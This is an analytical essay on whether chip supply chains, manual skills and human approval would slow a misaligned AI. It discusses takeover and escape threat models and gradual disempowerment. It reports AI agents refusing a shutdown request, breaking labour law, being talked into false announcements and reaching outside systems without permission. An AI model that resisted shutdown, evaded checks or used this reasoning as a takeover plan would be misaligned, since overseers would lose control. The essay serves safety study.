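Wafer makers melt pure silicon in quartz crucibles, grow it into large crystals and slice the crystals into thin discs called wafers. Lithography machines project circuit patterns onto each wafer, while other machines etch the patterns and add layers of material. Packaging joins the finished processors to memory chips, and the packaged chips go into data centre servers.

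| Stage | Who can do it | What machines do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purest quartz | Mainly two mines | Dig, crush and purify | Operate and repair the machinery |
| Wafers | About five large firms | Grow, slice and polish crystals | Set up and maintain equipment |
| Most advanced lithography machines | ASML alone | Shape and measure parts | Assemble, install, test and service |
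| Advanced processors | Mainly TSMC, Samsung and Intel | Move and process wafers | Repair machines and trace defects |
| Memory | Mainly SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Move and process wafers | Repair machines and trace defects |
| Packaging | TSMC and a few contractors | Stack and join chips | Set up lines and investigate failures |
| Data centres | Many firms | Run software and adjust cooling | Build halls and replace failed parts |
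| Electricity | Many firms | Balance supply and demand | Build and repair lines and power stations |

A less sophisticated stage of the chip supply chain, such as mining, can have the fewest suppliers. According to The Machine Behind AI, an online guide to the industry, 70–90% of the world's semiconductor-grade quartz comes from two mines at Spruce Pine, North Carolina. Hurricane Helene struck the district in September 2024, putting most of that supply at risk.

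Copper comes from many mines, but the ore is getting poorer. In the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder estimates that the average ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% today. He expects that mining a tonne of copper would take 1.4 times as much equipment if the economy doubled in size, and 3.3 times as much if it grew tenfold. Aluminium could replace copper in most electrical equipment, though the cables would be thicker. A copper shortage would therefore make growth more expensive, while a wafer maker that ran out of pure quartz might have to stop production.

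The finest chip patterns require lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. According to *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, written by an engineer at a Samsung chip plant in the United States, each machine costs about $300 million, weighs 180 tons and takes four or five months to assemble, or seven to nine months including installation. The engineer estimates that ASML, the Dutch company that makes them, can produce about 65 a year. *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) gives a similar rate, with 17 EUV machines sold in the third quarter of 2026. ASML expects demand to exceed its capacity in 2027 and 2028, and some customers are already asking about machines for 2030.

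The machines also need servicing after delivery. ASML earned €3.29 billion that quarter, more than a quarter of its sales, from servicing and upgrading equipment its customers already had, according to Market Business News' *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*. That figure is a poor measure of labour because it combines repairs with upgrades. A better measure would be the hours ASML engineers must spend on site per machine, especially if remote advice or AI began to reduce them.

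The Samsung engineer says everything in the most advanced chip plants is automatic except maintenance and repair. That work takes more people than the engineer suggests by comparing such a plant to a giant waffle oven that one person fixes every few months. The engineer also cites an industry projection that 39% of technician jobs in chip factories may be vacant by 2030, a shortage that would be unlikely if plants needed so few people.

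Memory is already scarce. On 28 October 2026 SK Hynix forecast that the shortage would last through 2030, as Ganglani (2026) reported in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*. SK Hynix benefits when customers worry about supply, but customers are also making commitments. Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026) reports that long-term agreements cover more than half of the company's capacity for 2027 and 2028. Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix* (2026) adds that a new $13 billion SK Hynix plant won't open until 2030. The company also expects robots and self-driving vehicles to increase demand, so the machines that would replace physical labour will compete with AI data centres for memory.

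Analysts disagree about which shortage matters most. Dylan Patel, quoted on the investor site Longport, says that packaging, then power, then data centres limited the growth of AI computing, and that chipmaking is now becoming the limit again. According to GMT8 Press, Stacy Rasgon of the research firm Bernstein considers electricity the biggest limit because the US grid would have to grow by 5% a year to support the investment that Nvidia predicts. TechSoda's *The Semiconductor Supercycle* picks out high-power transformers, a decades-old technology.

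Patel and Rasgon may both be right about different projects. A company with processors can't use them until it has a grid connection and a transformer, while a company with a powered hall may still need processors. An AI trying to expand would need all of these in the same place.

### Knowledge that isn't in the manuals

In a debate with Cotra about self-sufficient AI, Lee asked what would happen if everyone in the chip industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind. He thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants. Thousands of specialists in Taiwan each know specific details, such as the settings that keep one machine from causing one fault. They pick up this tacit knowledge on the job and seldom write it down.

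The Samsung engineer's account of defects helps explain why textbooks wouldn't be enough. A wafer goes through thousands of steps, and changing step 50 might cause a fault at step 350. Some faults appear only when a plant processes a thousand wafers a day. So engineers have to run real wafers, examine the failures, adjust the machines and try again. One run can take months, and plants making the newest chips have usually needed one or two years to get enough of their chips working.

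In one of her two replies, Cotra said she expects companies to have trained AI on much of this work before anyone vanishes, because automating it would be profitable. This has already started, as the engineer's own job is to build AI systems, including language models, for Samsung's manufacturing. But training needs data, and the engineer warns that sensors sometimes miss the signal that would explain a defect.

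Lee also questioned the profit from replacing the staff. Doing so would save their wages, but he doubted that the plants would run much faster. The engineer shares this doubt, estimating that even perfectly reliable humanoid robots might raise a plant's output by less than 1%. If a robot confused two similar seals and fitted the wrong one, the losses could be enormous, so any owner would want months of testing first.

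Cotra answered that the money to be made is mainly in building more plants. The magazine's interviewer, Clara Collier, pointed out that the United States lacks trained people to staff them. Lee accepted that extra plants would be profitable and suggested that moving Taiwanese know-how to America might be the main obstacle. In a report by IBM and the industry association SEMI, about 80% of executives call access to local AI chips, talent and platforms essential, though the shift to local supply is slower than buyers and suppliers want.

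If he is right, companies have a strong reason to put that know-how into AI even if they never replace a technician. An AI that coached new staff through repairs in an American plant would need the knowledge that experts in Taiwan have. The plant could employ as many people as before but would no longer depend on them alone for that knowledge. Two useful signs of this change would be how many experienced staff a company has to send to each new plant abroad, and how quickly that plant's share of working chips catches up with the home plant's.

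Cotra also replied that a sufficiently intelligent AI could relearn the work. It would read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. This seems plausible, but the trials take time. If each wafer run took three months and the AI needed twenty runs, each depending on lessons from the last, it would need five years, however quickly it analysed the results. It could investigate separate faults in parallel, and better analysis might reduce the number of runs. Mistakes could also damage machines that it had no way to replace.

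Relearning might therefore cut the decades Lee describes to years, but probably not to weeks. Training on the job is more worrying for anyone relying on this delay, because companies would pay for it and finish much of it before a conflict began.

### Whether more money would bring more chips

Binder's first post estimates that an economy run entirely by machines could double in about a year. A commenter replied that doubling advanced chip production every year might be difficult with current technology, and that this could be the main limit on growth. Binder answered that chips are too small a part of the necessary equipment to limit the growth of everything else.

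In the fastest-growing economy possible in his model, electronics of all kinds make up 6.4% of output, compared with 1.1% today, and data centres make up 0.5%. The shares are small because he expects each server to do the work of many people. A server with eight AI chips costs about $425,000, including its share of the building, cooling and power equipment, and could replace about 130 workers on his central estimate of the computing needed to match a human brain.

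That estimate is very uncertain, and its plausible range spans four orders of magnitude. If matching a brain took a hundred times as much computing, each server would replace only 1.3 workers, at a cost of more than $300,000 per worker. Binder accepts that costs a thousand times higher could slow growth considerably, but he expects them to fall quickly.

He also argues that an economy can make up for long construction times by building more at once. Suppose a chip plant takes three years to build and the economy doubles every year. Builders would have to start plants today for an economy eight times as large. This could still be affordable, because eight times a small share of today's output may still be small.

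The commenter wasn't convinced that spending could expand such a complex industry so quickly, and suggested that the limit might appear at the fourth doubling rather than the first. Four doublings would make the economy sixteen times larger. If demand for EUV machines grew at the same rate, ASML would have to make about 1,000 a year instead of 65. Its mirror and laser suppliers would have to expand too, and so would the firms that make their tools.

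Recent prices support the commenter's doubt, at least in the short run. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* reports that the chip market's growth now comes mainly from rising prices, and that the market is growing by only 11% in constant dollars. SK Hynix's revenue more than quadrupled in a year, according to Root.cz, but extra revenue can't move a plant's opening from 2030 to next spring.

Some of the delay, however, comes from caution. Market Business News points out that ASML has to pay for new capacity before it delivers any machines, and that its customers may change their plans in the meantime. The company is considering going beyond a 30% expansion it has already discussed for 2028. A planner certain of future demand could have started earlier and ordered more. Today's shortages therefore suggest a tighter limit than an economy would face after years of preparing for rapid growth.

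Binder was describing an economy whose factories are already arranged for growth, which he distinguishes from how fast today's mix of factories could expand. A misaligned AI that appeared soon would have to start with today's mix, so current order books are better evidence of how long physical limits would delay it than Binder's long-run shares are.

The Samsung engineer imagines an AI that does all office work at ten times human speed and also has capable humanoid robots. The engineer expects such an AI to raise the growth of advanced chip production from 14% a year to between 16.8% and 18.2% over two or three years. If sustained, those rates would shorten the doubling time from 5.3 years to a little over four.

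The engineer calls this "ultimately a guess" and used an AI model heavily in the research and writing. The list of limits is more convincing than the percentages. The engineer would reconsider if AI helped ASML expand production from about 65 to more than 200 EUV machines a year within two years. The 30% expansion under discussion is much smaller.

Another commenter asked whether the argument concerned only the most advanced chips. Manufacturers can make less advanced chips without EUV, and ASML sold 85 machines of the older DUV type in the same quarter as the 17 EUV machines. An AI competing with other AIs would want the best chips, but one trying only to survive could accept slower chips that use more electricity. It would still need wafers, chemicals, spare parts and power, but it might not need EUV machines, which are the hardest to replace.

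### What the chain can and can't prevent

In 2026, the chip supply chain would be a serious obstacle for an AI that tried to survive without people, because people still do essential work at every stage in the table.

The AI wouldn't have to replace them all on the first day. Suppose, as a made-up rate, that 10% of its remaining servers failed each year and nobody made new ones. It would still have 59% of them after five years and 35% after ten, though a real fleet would fail faster as it aged. This could give the AI years to rebuild chip production, particularly if it had bought spare parts beforehand. It would need robots that repair the grid sooner than robots that make chips, because a working server is useless once its power line comes down.

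Shortages also slow the growth of AI before any conflict starts. With fewer processors and less memory, companies can run fewer copies of an AI and build fewer robots, which gives people more time to find out whether the AI's aims are safe. This protection is temporary, because every shortage encourages companies to expand and automate production.

The supply chain gives much less protection if people keep working under an AI's control. A strike at ASML or TSMC could stop the AI from expanding, but it wouldn't shut down the servers already running, which might have years of use left. The strikers would need to hold out long enough for the lack of new hardware to matter.

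The existing equipment could do a great deal of harm in that time. Binder allows about 12 kilowatts for each server, so a one-gigawatt data centre could power about 83,000 servers. On his central estimate, they could do as much mental work as about 11 million workers. A shortage of quartz, memory or lithography machines would leave all of that computing available to the people or AI controlling it. To stop the computing quickly, people would have to switch off the servers or cut their electricity.

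## Checking who directs the machines and who can stop them

Anyone who can reach the breakers can switch off a data centre, but the shutdown is much harder to live with if its servers were running every food warehouse in the region. How much protection the switch gives depends on which work people have handed over to AI and whether they could go back to doing it themselves.

### Four ways to run a warehouse

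Imagine a refrigerated warehouse that supplies supermarkets. Cranes lift pallets on and off shelves, conveyors take them to the lorries, and a control system keeps the food cold. The owner could run the same machines in any of four ways.

| Arrangement | What happens in the warehouse | What an inspector could try |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed program | The cranes follow rules that an engineer wrote years ago | Disconnect any AI and check that nothing changes |
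| AI scheduling | People decide what to store and where to send it, and an AI chooses the order of the jobs | Have staff work from a handwritten list for a shift |
| AI direction with approval | An AI also chooses purchases, destinations and temperatures, and a manager has to agree | Slip in an absurd request and see whether the manager refuses it |
| AI direction with nobody able to step in | An AI makes the same choices, and staff couldn't run the warehouse without it before the food spoiled | Switch the AI off without warning and time how long staff take to restart deliveries |

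A misaligned AI would gain almost nothing from a warehouse run by the fixed program, however many cranes it had, because the AI would first have to break into the control system and rewrite it. An AI that only chooses the order of jobs directs the machines in a small way, as in the courier example. It could delay the milk, but it couldn't send the food somewhere else or order new equipment. The warehouse becomes machinery that an AI might use for its own purposes only when the AI directs the whole operation.

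If the manager must approve the AI's proposals, they take effect whenever she says yes. Whether she could do without the AI depends on how long the warehouse can stand idle and how long staff need to get it running by hand. Suppose the food spoils after eight hours. If staff need three hours to take over, she can switch the AI off without losing the food. If the experienced staff have left and the job now takes three days, she can't, even though the machines, the AI and her contract haven't changed.

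The two kinds of AI direction look alike on paper. Zhu and Cai warn that a button for taking control doesn't prove that a person has control. Approvals can also fail because requests are too frequent, are too technical, or arrive after the decision that mattered, and because people get used to saying yes. A manager who has approved 9,997 of the last 10,000 requests may have an excellent AI or may have stopped reading them. Submitting an absurd request would show which is true.

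Zhu and Cai add that a series of permitted steps can produce a result that nobody would have permitted. The warehouse manager might approve a larger generator in March, a fuel contract in April and a stronger door for the control room in May. Each is sensible, but together they make the site harder to shut down.

### AI systems in charge of small businesses

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how a version of the company's Claude model, named Claudius, ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claudius found suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers, while people filled the fridge. At first it lost money, partly because staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes well below cost. Anthropic concluded that it wouldn't hire Claudius to run an office vending business.

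In the second phase, newer models and better tools mostly ended the loss-making weeks. One of the most useful changes was making Claudius look up prices and delivery times before it answered a customer. Claudius still couldn't pay for anything itself, so it had to check with a person before each purchase.

Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents, also gave Claudius an AI manager called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Both AIs were ready to agree a price for onions months in advance, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Anthropic thinks Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots because they ran on the same model. One shop is weak evidence, but it counts against having an AI supervise a copy of itself.

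Andon Labs then moved to larger businesses. At Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, an agent called Luna received $100,000, a debit card and instructions to make a profit. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports that the shop was down $62,000 after four months. But etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that just over $60,000 was left after five months, so one of the articles may have confused the money spent with the money remaining. By then the shop had taken about $20,000 in sales, and running the AI had cost about as much.

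Luna approved every request for time off, including some that left the shop with no staff and forced it to close. One employee said she had to "boss the boss". According to etailment, Andon Labs stepped in several times because Luna didn't reliably follow labour law.

People started and completed the process behind Luna's best-known decision, the dismissal of a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* explains that Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it. Staff at Andon Labs asked it to find the policy and consider whether the worker was still suitable. The AI recommended dismissal, and people reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

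Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm run by an agent called Mona, which arranged the electricity and internet and obtained a permit for outdoor seating, but also bought 3,000 rubber gloves and sometimes failed to order bread. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports sales of $5,700 in the first weeks against more than $16,000 of spending. Start-up costs explain some of the gap, but the café has not become profitable. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports that in November the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days the AI cost at least as much as the café took in.

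Andon Labs formally employs Luna's workers, guarantees their pay and intervenes when it thinks it should, so the shop is much closer to AI direction with approval than to a business that nobody could take back. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that co-founder Lukas Petersson says Andon's AI-run businesses have no human decision-makers, which is roughly true of the daily choices.

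The experiments are better evidence about how people respond to instructions from an AI than about profits. Baristas and shop assistants followed an AI's instructions for months, a small-scale version of AI controlling institutions while people do the physical work. But they knew it was an experiment with a human employer behind it, so their cooperation is weak evidence of how people would respond to a real takeover.

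Two incidents also show why human control shouldn't depend on persuading the AI. During a vote on a name for Claudius's new manager, employees led Claudius to announce that a man called Mihir was the shop's chief executive, and the project's overseers had to take back control. A different Andon agent, which bought supplies for a Fortune conference, refused a staff member's request to shut itself down and hand over to a human. The refusal may have been right, since the staff member was only a customer and the agent had also turned down a forged letter. But a warehouse manager needs a switch that works whether or not the AI believes she is the manager.

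### A laboratory agent with limits

*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of a stricter arrangement at a chemistry laboratory in Toronto. People prepared 28 small samples to find which chemical best produced a dye. An AI agent then chose which sample to measure next, interpreted the results and asked for repeats. A researcher approved the goal, the method, the samples and the number of measurements once, at the start. The agent didn't need permission for each measurement, but software checked every request before it reached the measuring instrument.

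The longest period without a message from the researcher was 8 hours and 27 minutes, during which the agent submitted 13 samples and analysed 16 results. Over the whole project, the agent used its software tools 465 times, and the checks refused or postponed 12 requests. Most of these were mundane, such as attempts to submit a sample already in the queue. In one case, the agent tried to start a measurement before the researcher had switched on its permission. When the software refused, the agent posted a request for the researcher.

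This is encouraging, but Liu and colleagues also report gaps. About 20 minutes after approving the limits, the researcher decided to measure every sample and raised the maximum from 20 measurements to 30. The system had no way to amend an approved limit, so the change was made directly in the database, bypassing the approval step. This caused no harm. But if people can change a limit that way, the agent's good behaviour may depend on whether it can reach the same database.

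The emergency stop is also unproven, because nobody used it while the agent was running the real instrument. The checks control which requests reach the instrument but don't assess whether an experiment is dangerous, so a harmful experiment that used an approved method could pass.

An inspector should also ask where each check runs. Nine of the 12 refusals came from the software process that ran the agent, and three came from the computer attached to the instrument. Either place works for catching mistakes. A separate computer would be safer against an agent trying to get around the checks, because the agent would have to break into it. This is a practical concern, because OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that their AI agents had reached real outside systems without permission.

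### What separates one AI from the whole economy

An AI that controlled one warehouse would still have to deal with thousands of other companies. Their owners could refuse to cooperate, and many would use different AI models. Some of their machines have no outside network connection, and others have a manual override and staff who remember how to run them by hand. All of these barriers weaken if companies buy from the same few AI suppliers and their staff stop practising manual operation.

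Separate owners provide less protection if the same model makes decisions for all of them. Suppose ten warehouse companies each use a different AI, and each AI independently has a 1% chance of a serious hidden flaw. The chance that all ten are flawed is 0.01¹⁰, which is effectively zero. If all ten use the same model, that chance rises to 1%.

If each AI model has a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that at least one of ten companies has a flawed AI is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%, when they all use different models, compared with 1% when they share one. Using ten suppliers therefore leads to more small failures but almost no chance of a total one, which is better for someone worried about takeover. In practice, different models aren't fully independent, because companies train them on much of the same material. But AIs can share a flaw without acting together, as when ten copies of a model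 each order too many gloves.

Isolation can disappear for ordinary commercial reasons. If nothing outside a warehouse can reach its cooling system, an AI in the company's office has to ask a person to change the temperature. The owner might then connect the AI to the cooling system after learning that it could cut the electricity bill by adjusting the cooling every minute. A supplier that maintains many customers' systems may also want a remote connection to each, and whoever controlled those connections could reach every site.

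An isolated machine is also vulnerable to anyone who can physically reach it. Zhu and Cai describe RentAHuman, a marketplace where an AI agent can advertise a task, choose an applicant and release the payment. They cite a preprint that examined 303 tasks on the site and traced 99 of them to channels meant for software. Some tasks on the site involved impersonating people or getting round identity checks. The preprint covered one website at one point in time, so it doesn't show how common such jobs are, but a warehouse that relies on isolation also needs to check its visitors.

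Manual override usually means being able to stop the machines, which is easier than running them. Stopping one warehouse is tolerable because others can supply the shops for a few days. If every warehouse uses the same AI and people lose confidence in it, all the warehouses have to stop together, and none are left to supply the shops. Buying AI from one supplier therefore makes stopping the machines more disruptive when people most need to do it.

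Manual skill may decline before an AI can replace it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that companies and workers invest less in a skill once they expect AI to take it over. An apprentice who thinks cranes will soon run themselves may choose another trade, and the shortage of crane operators then gives the owner another reason to buy the AI. The people who could have passed the switch-off test may have retired before an inspector runs it.

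### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control of their future even if no AI tried to seize it. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well for two reasons. People steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Economies and governments also can't function without human work, so they have to keep people alive, educated and fairly cooperative.

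For more than a century, about 60% of US national income has gone to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI did most of the work, wages would shrink, and people would have less power to steer the economy through what they buy. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to citizens than one funded by taxes on their wages. The companies could use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which would make them richer still. So people's loss of influence in one of these areas would weaken their influence in the others.

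The result might look like prosperity. In the milder version, people remain rich, perhaps through shares or government payments, but have little say in what the economy does. In the harsher version, AI companies outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues say that making each AI follow its designer's intentions wouldn't be enough to prevent either outcome, because every company could have an obedient AI and still feel forced to replace its staff.

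If people could lose their influence without any conflict with a misaligned AI, the physical delay measures only part of the danger. Slow machinery would still give people more time by slowing the automation itself.

Pensioners are evidence against the thesis that losing work by itself means losing power. They do little paid work, yet democratic governments seldom ignore them, because they vote and own property. If AI systems faithfully obeyed owners and elected governments, a population that no longer worked could still use its votes and shares to demand a large part of the economy's income and to forbid what it disliked.

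Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live in countries that still need workers, soldiers and officials, who would resist a government that cancelled elections. A country where machines did those jobs would lose that safeguard. This reply is strongest for the army and the police, but it shifts the question from wages to who commands the machines, which laws can partly settle while people still have the power to pass them. The objection makes gradual disempowerment look avoidable, but it gives no reason to think that people will avoid it.

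### What it costs to keep people involved

The warehouse owner could keep human approval, isolate the controls, train staff to run the site by hand and use more than one AI supplier. All four cost money, but some versions are much cheaper than others.

Suppose the AI makes 600 decisions a day and a manager needs two minutes for each. Reviewing them all would take 20 hours a day, so the manager would either hire help or stop reading. If she reviews only the 15 that involve a new supplier, new equipment or a safety setting, she needs half an hour. But somebody other than the AI has to write the rule that picks out those 15. Zhu and Cai also recommend spending limits and explicit conditions for renewing an AI's authority. A permission that expires every year would cost the warehouse almost nothing and force someone to reconsider it.

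Isolating the controls would lose most of the savings from adjusting the cooling every minute. One compromise would be to let the AI read the temperatures but have a person enter any change. Another would be to fit a separate device that keeps the temperature within a safe range whatever the AI requests.

If the warehouse works three shifts a day and practises by running one shift a month by hand at half speed, it loses about 0.6% of its output. Keeping enough trained workers available can be expensive. If the warehouse needs 40 people to run by hand and only five with the AI, the owner has to pay the other 35 or find them when needed. Several warehouses could share a reserve crew, which would work well if one AI failed but badly if they all used the same AI and had to switch it off together.

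Using a second supplier means connecting and testing another model. Andon Labs has switched the model behind its Stockholm café from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to GPT-5.5, according to ynet's *הסיוט הגדול הגיע*, so switching is possible for a small business. A warehouse owner would want to test a new model more thoroughly before letting it move pallets above people's heads.

These costs matter because margins can be thin. If the warehouse earns 3% on its sales and the safeguards cost 2% of sales, they take two thirds of the profit. A rival without safeguards could charge less. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to fall behind for this reason, possibly until they can't compete at all.

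The business experiments so far suggest the opposite. Claudius did better when it had to follow procedures, and Luna's employees kept the shop going by correcting the AI's mistakes. While an AI makes expensive errors, supervision pays for itself, so owners need little persuading to keep it. The pressure to remove human supervisors will grow as errors become rarer, so supervision may look most wasteful when the AI is most capable. Where little is at stake, people can already do without it. In another experiment, Anthropic let AI agents trade employees' belongings with one another without anyone approving the deals.

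A single company also has too little reason to pay for protection against takeover, because it bears the whole cost while everyone shares the benefit. A law could solve this within a country by requiring every warehouse to keep a trained crew. Shoppers would pay slightly more, but no domestic rival could gain by skipping the expense, and foreign warehouses are too far away to compete for daily deliveries of fresh milk.

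International competition makes such rules harder to keep for chip plants and even harder for armed forces, which could lose a battle by waiting a minute for approval. Trained crews and separate controls may last longer there than approvals do, because they mainly add expense rather than delay. Electricity and water companies face much less pressure, since their customers can't easily switch to a foreign supplier. They could keep staff who can run the system by hand for a small addition to customers' bills. A power company that can still run its grid without AI can also cut off a data centre without blacking out the city.

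## Estimating how fast the remaining work could be automated

Trained crews and manual controls protect people only while the machines still need human labor, so the value of these safeguards depends on how long the remaining physical work takes to automate. The fastest forecasts involve an industrial explosion, in which robots and factories build more robots and factories, which build still more. Industry can't grow like that today because a factory can't make its own workers.

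Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought have estimated the speed of such an explosion, and so has Binder. Using different methods, both estimate that the number of machines would double roughly every year. Both estimates assume that machines can already do all the physical work, so neither covers how long it will take to get there.

### From instructed workers to self-copying factories

Davidson and Hadshar describe three stages, beginning with people who work on an AI's instructions. Their note for Forethought gets to its roughly tenfold rise in output by multiplying three guesses:

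2 (better workers) × 3 (better-run firms) × 2 (office workers taking manual jobs) = 12

They round this down to ten. To estimate the gain from better workers, they point out that American labourers earn from $13 to $26 an hour, and that a firm's best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as its average worker. The best firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. In its summary of the note, Forethought allows a few years for all this.

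The multiplication probably counts some of the gain twice, because the best firms often already have the best workers. They may also have better machines, which advice through an earpiece can't supply. Binder uses a much smaller figure for good management. In the data he uses, a plant near the top of its industry gets about 50% more out of the same inputs than an average plant, and he thinks AI could close about a third of such gaps. If the gain from management were 17% instead of threefold, the first stage would raise output less than fivefold. That would still be a very large change, and AI would direct a lot of manual work before anyone had built many new robots.

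In the second stage, machines do this work and make all their own parts. Factories would make parts for each other's machines, so no single robot would have to copy itself. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double in about a year at first, whereas the most recent doubling took six years.

The third stage is manufacturing by very small machines. Small things are quicker to build, and bacteria multiply faster than larger organisms. Davidson and Hadshar use animals as a rough guide to the limit. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days, and rats in about six weeks. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a later podcast with Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill, keeps the same three stages and discusses a case for weekly doublings. But these animals can't make industrial tools such as lathes, and nobody has built a tiny machine that can. The second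 stage matters far more for judging the next ten years.

### Two routes to a one-year doubling

Davidson and Hadshar's preferred calculation compares what factories produce with what they cost. In 2022, US manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If they had made only buildings and equipment, they would have needed about two years to match what they already had. Davidson and Hadshar cut this to a year or less, mainly because an AI might run the same factories two to four times as productively.

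The other calculation estimates how long a humanoid robot would take to earn back its price. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night does three times as much work, and Davidson and Hadshar double that to account for better direction, so the robot's work is worth $240,000 a year. If the robot costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. That price applies only if the factory already exists. Building new factories quickly raises the estimate to between one and two years, and saving the wages of engineers and managers lowers it to about one year.

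However, a robot's payback time in dollars is different from the time robots would take to copy themselves. A robot's work is worth a human wage only while workers are scarce, and a hundred million robots would make labor much less scarce. Davidson and Hadshar give this calculation less weight. Their note also gives inconsistent times for the first doubling, about a year in the main text and "a few years" at the end of the appendix. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars all doubled about every two years when demand was strong. One year isn't absurd, but the evidence for two years is better.

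Later doublings could go faster because manufacturers improve with practice. If the cost of making a robot halves, the same resources produce twice as many robots, and the doubling time halves. Davidson and Hadshar had no trustworthy figures for robots, so they looked at other industries. They concluded that the number of robots would probably have to double one to five times before the growth rate doubled.

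Nine doublings at a steady one a year take nine years. If the doubling time halves after every five doublings, they take seven years, and if it halves after every three, they take five and a quarter. If it halves after every doubling, all nine take just under two years, and the last takes less than a day and a half, which is too short for concrete to cure. Practice can shorten the doubling time only until waits such as curing make up most of it.

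### What an input-output table adds

Binder avoids the problem with wages by using the input-output tables behind his task breakdown, which record what each industry buys from the others. The entries are in dollars, but Binder considers them detailed enough to track the tonnes and kilowatt-hours being bought. In 1945 Wassily Leontief, who invented the method, used it to project US steel demand in 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points.

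Binder takes the US table for 2017, which covers about 400 industries, and adds data on how much equipment each industry holds and how quickly that equipment wears out. He then calculates the Von Neumann growth rate, the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it puts everything it makes into making more.

A tiny economy with made-up numbers shows how the calculation works. It has 150 identical machines and produces only machines and steel. A machine in the workshop can build one new machine a year from 2 tonnes of steel. A machine in the steelworks makes 4 tonnes of steel a year. One machine in six wears out each year, so 25 need replacing.

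| Machines in workshop | Machines in steelworks | Steel made (tonnes) | New machines | Gain after wear | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 400 | 50 | 25 | 17% |
| 100 | 50 | 200 | 100 | 75 | 50% |
| 125 | 25 | 100 | 50 | 25 | 17% |

Steel piles up unused if too many machines are in the steelworks, and the workshop stands idle for lack of steel if too few are. The split in the middle row wastes nothing, and its 50% growth rate is this economy's Von Neumann rate. If each new machine starts work as soon as it is ready, growth compounds continuously, and the doubling time is 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the rate, which gives 0.693 / 0.5, or about 1.4 years.

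In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder solves the same problem for all the industries at once, replacing the workers with data centres and robots that cost $30,000 each. His central growth rate is 0.788 a year, which gives a doubling time of about ten and a half months (0.693 / 0.788 years). That assumes factories run around the clock, as in a wartime mobilisation, with pauses for maintenance. At the hours factories keep now, the rate is 0.56 a year and doubling takes about 15 months.

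Data from other rich countries give comparable rates, so the result isn't peculiar to American industry. The result does depend on Binder's cost figures, and his May 2026 revision of them moderately lowered the growth rates.

### What would slow it down

The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time in Binder's central case. The rates are his, and the doubling times in months are calculated from them, except in the consumption row, where he gives the doubling time directly.

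| Change | Rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 10½ months |
| New buildings start work 6 months late, equipment about 5 weeks late | 0.66 | 13 months |
| Oil and gas extraction needs 5 times the equipment | 0.58 | 14 months |
| Robots and computing cost 10 times as much | 0.46 | 18 months |
| Buildings start work 2 years late, equipment 6 months late | 0.46 | 18 months |
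| Solar power and batteries replace fossil fuels | 0.45 | 18 months |
| People consume half of all output | – | 20 months |

Expensive robots and computers matter little, because together they make up only about 2% of output in the fastest-growing economy. Poorer metal ores matter even less, lowering the rate by about 0.02.

Oil is a more serious problem. Binder calculates that building an economy four times the present size would use up most of the remaining oil. Switching to solar or nuclear power would let growth continue, but more slowly.

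Delays sacrifice more growth in a fast economy than in a slow one. A company that waits two years for a factory today loses two years' interest on its money. If the economy doubles every ten months, the machines and steel in an unfinished factory could have multiplied more than fourfold in that time. Binder expects round-the-clock building to shorten these delays. Tesla put up its Shanghai factory in 168 days. Much of the material also arrives near the end of a build, so the average delay is only about half the construction time.

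Higher mining and energy costs combined with moderate delays give a doubling time of about 14 months. If people also save according to a standard economic rule, it rises to 26 months. The result therefore holds under every physical objection that Binder tests, with a doubling time of about two years at most.

Binder assumes full automation, meaning that robots do every job, but doesn't test this assumption. Suppose the steelworks in the small example has a furnace lining that only a trained person can replace. The economy can then grow only until all its trained people are busy, however many machines it has. Binder says that a forecast of slow growth amounts to a forecast that full automation won't happen, and that this forecast "may be right".

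### Starting from today's economy

Even if machines could do everything tomorrow, the first doubling would take longer than ten months, because today's economy resembles one of the wasteful rows in the small example. It mostly makes consumer goods and services, so it would first have to build the machines that make machines. Machinery makes up 1.1% of US output and would make up 17% in the fastest-growing economy. Construction would have to rise from under 5% to nearly 20%.

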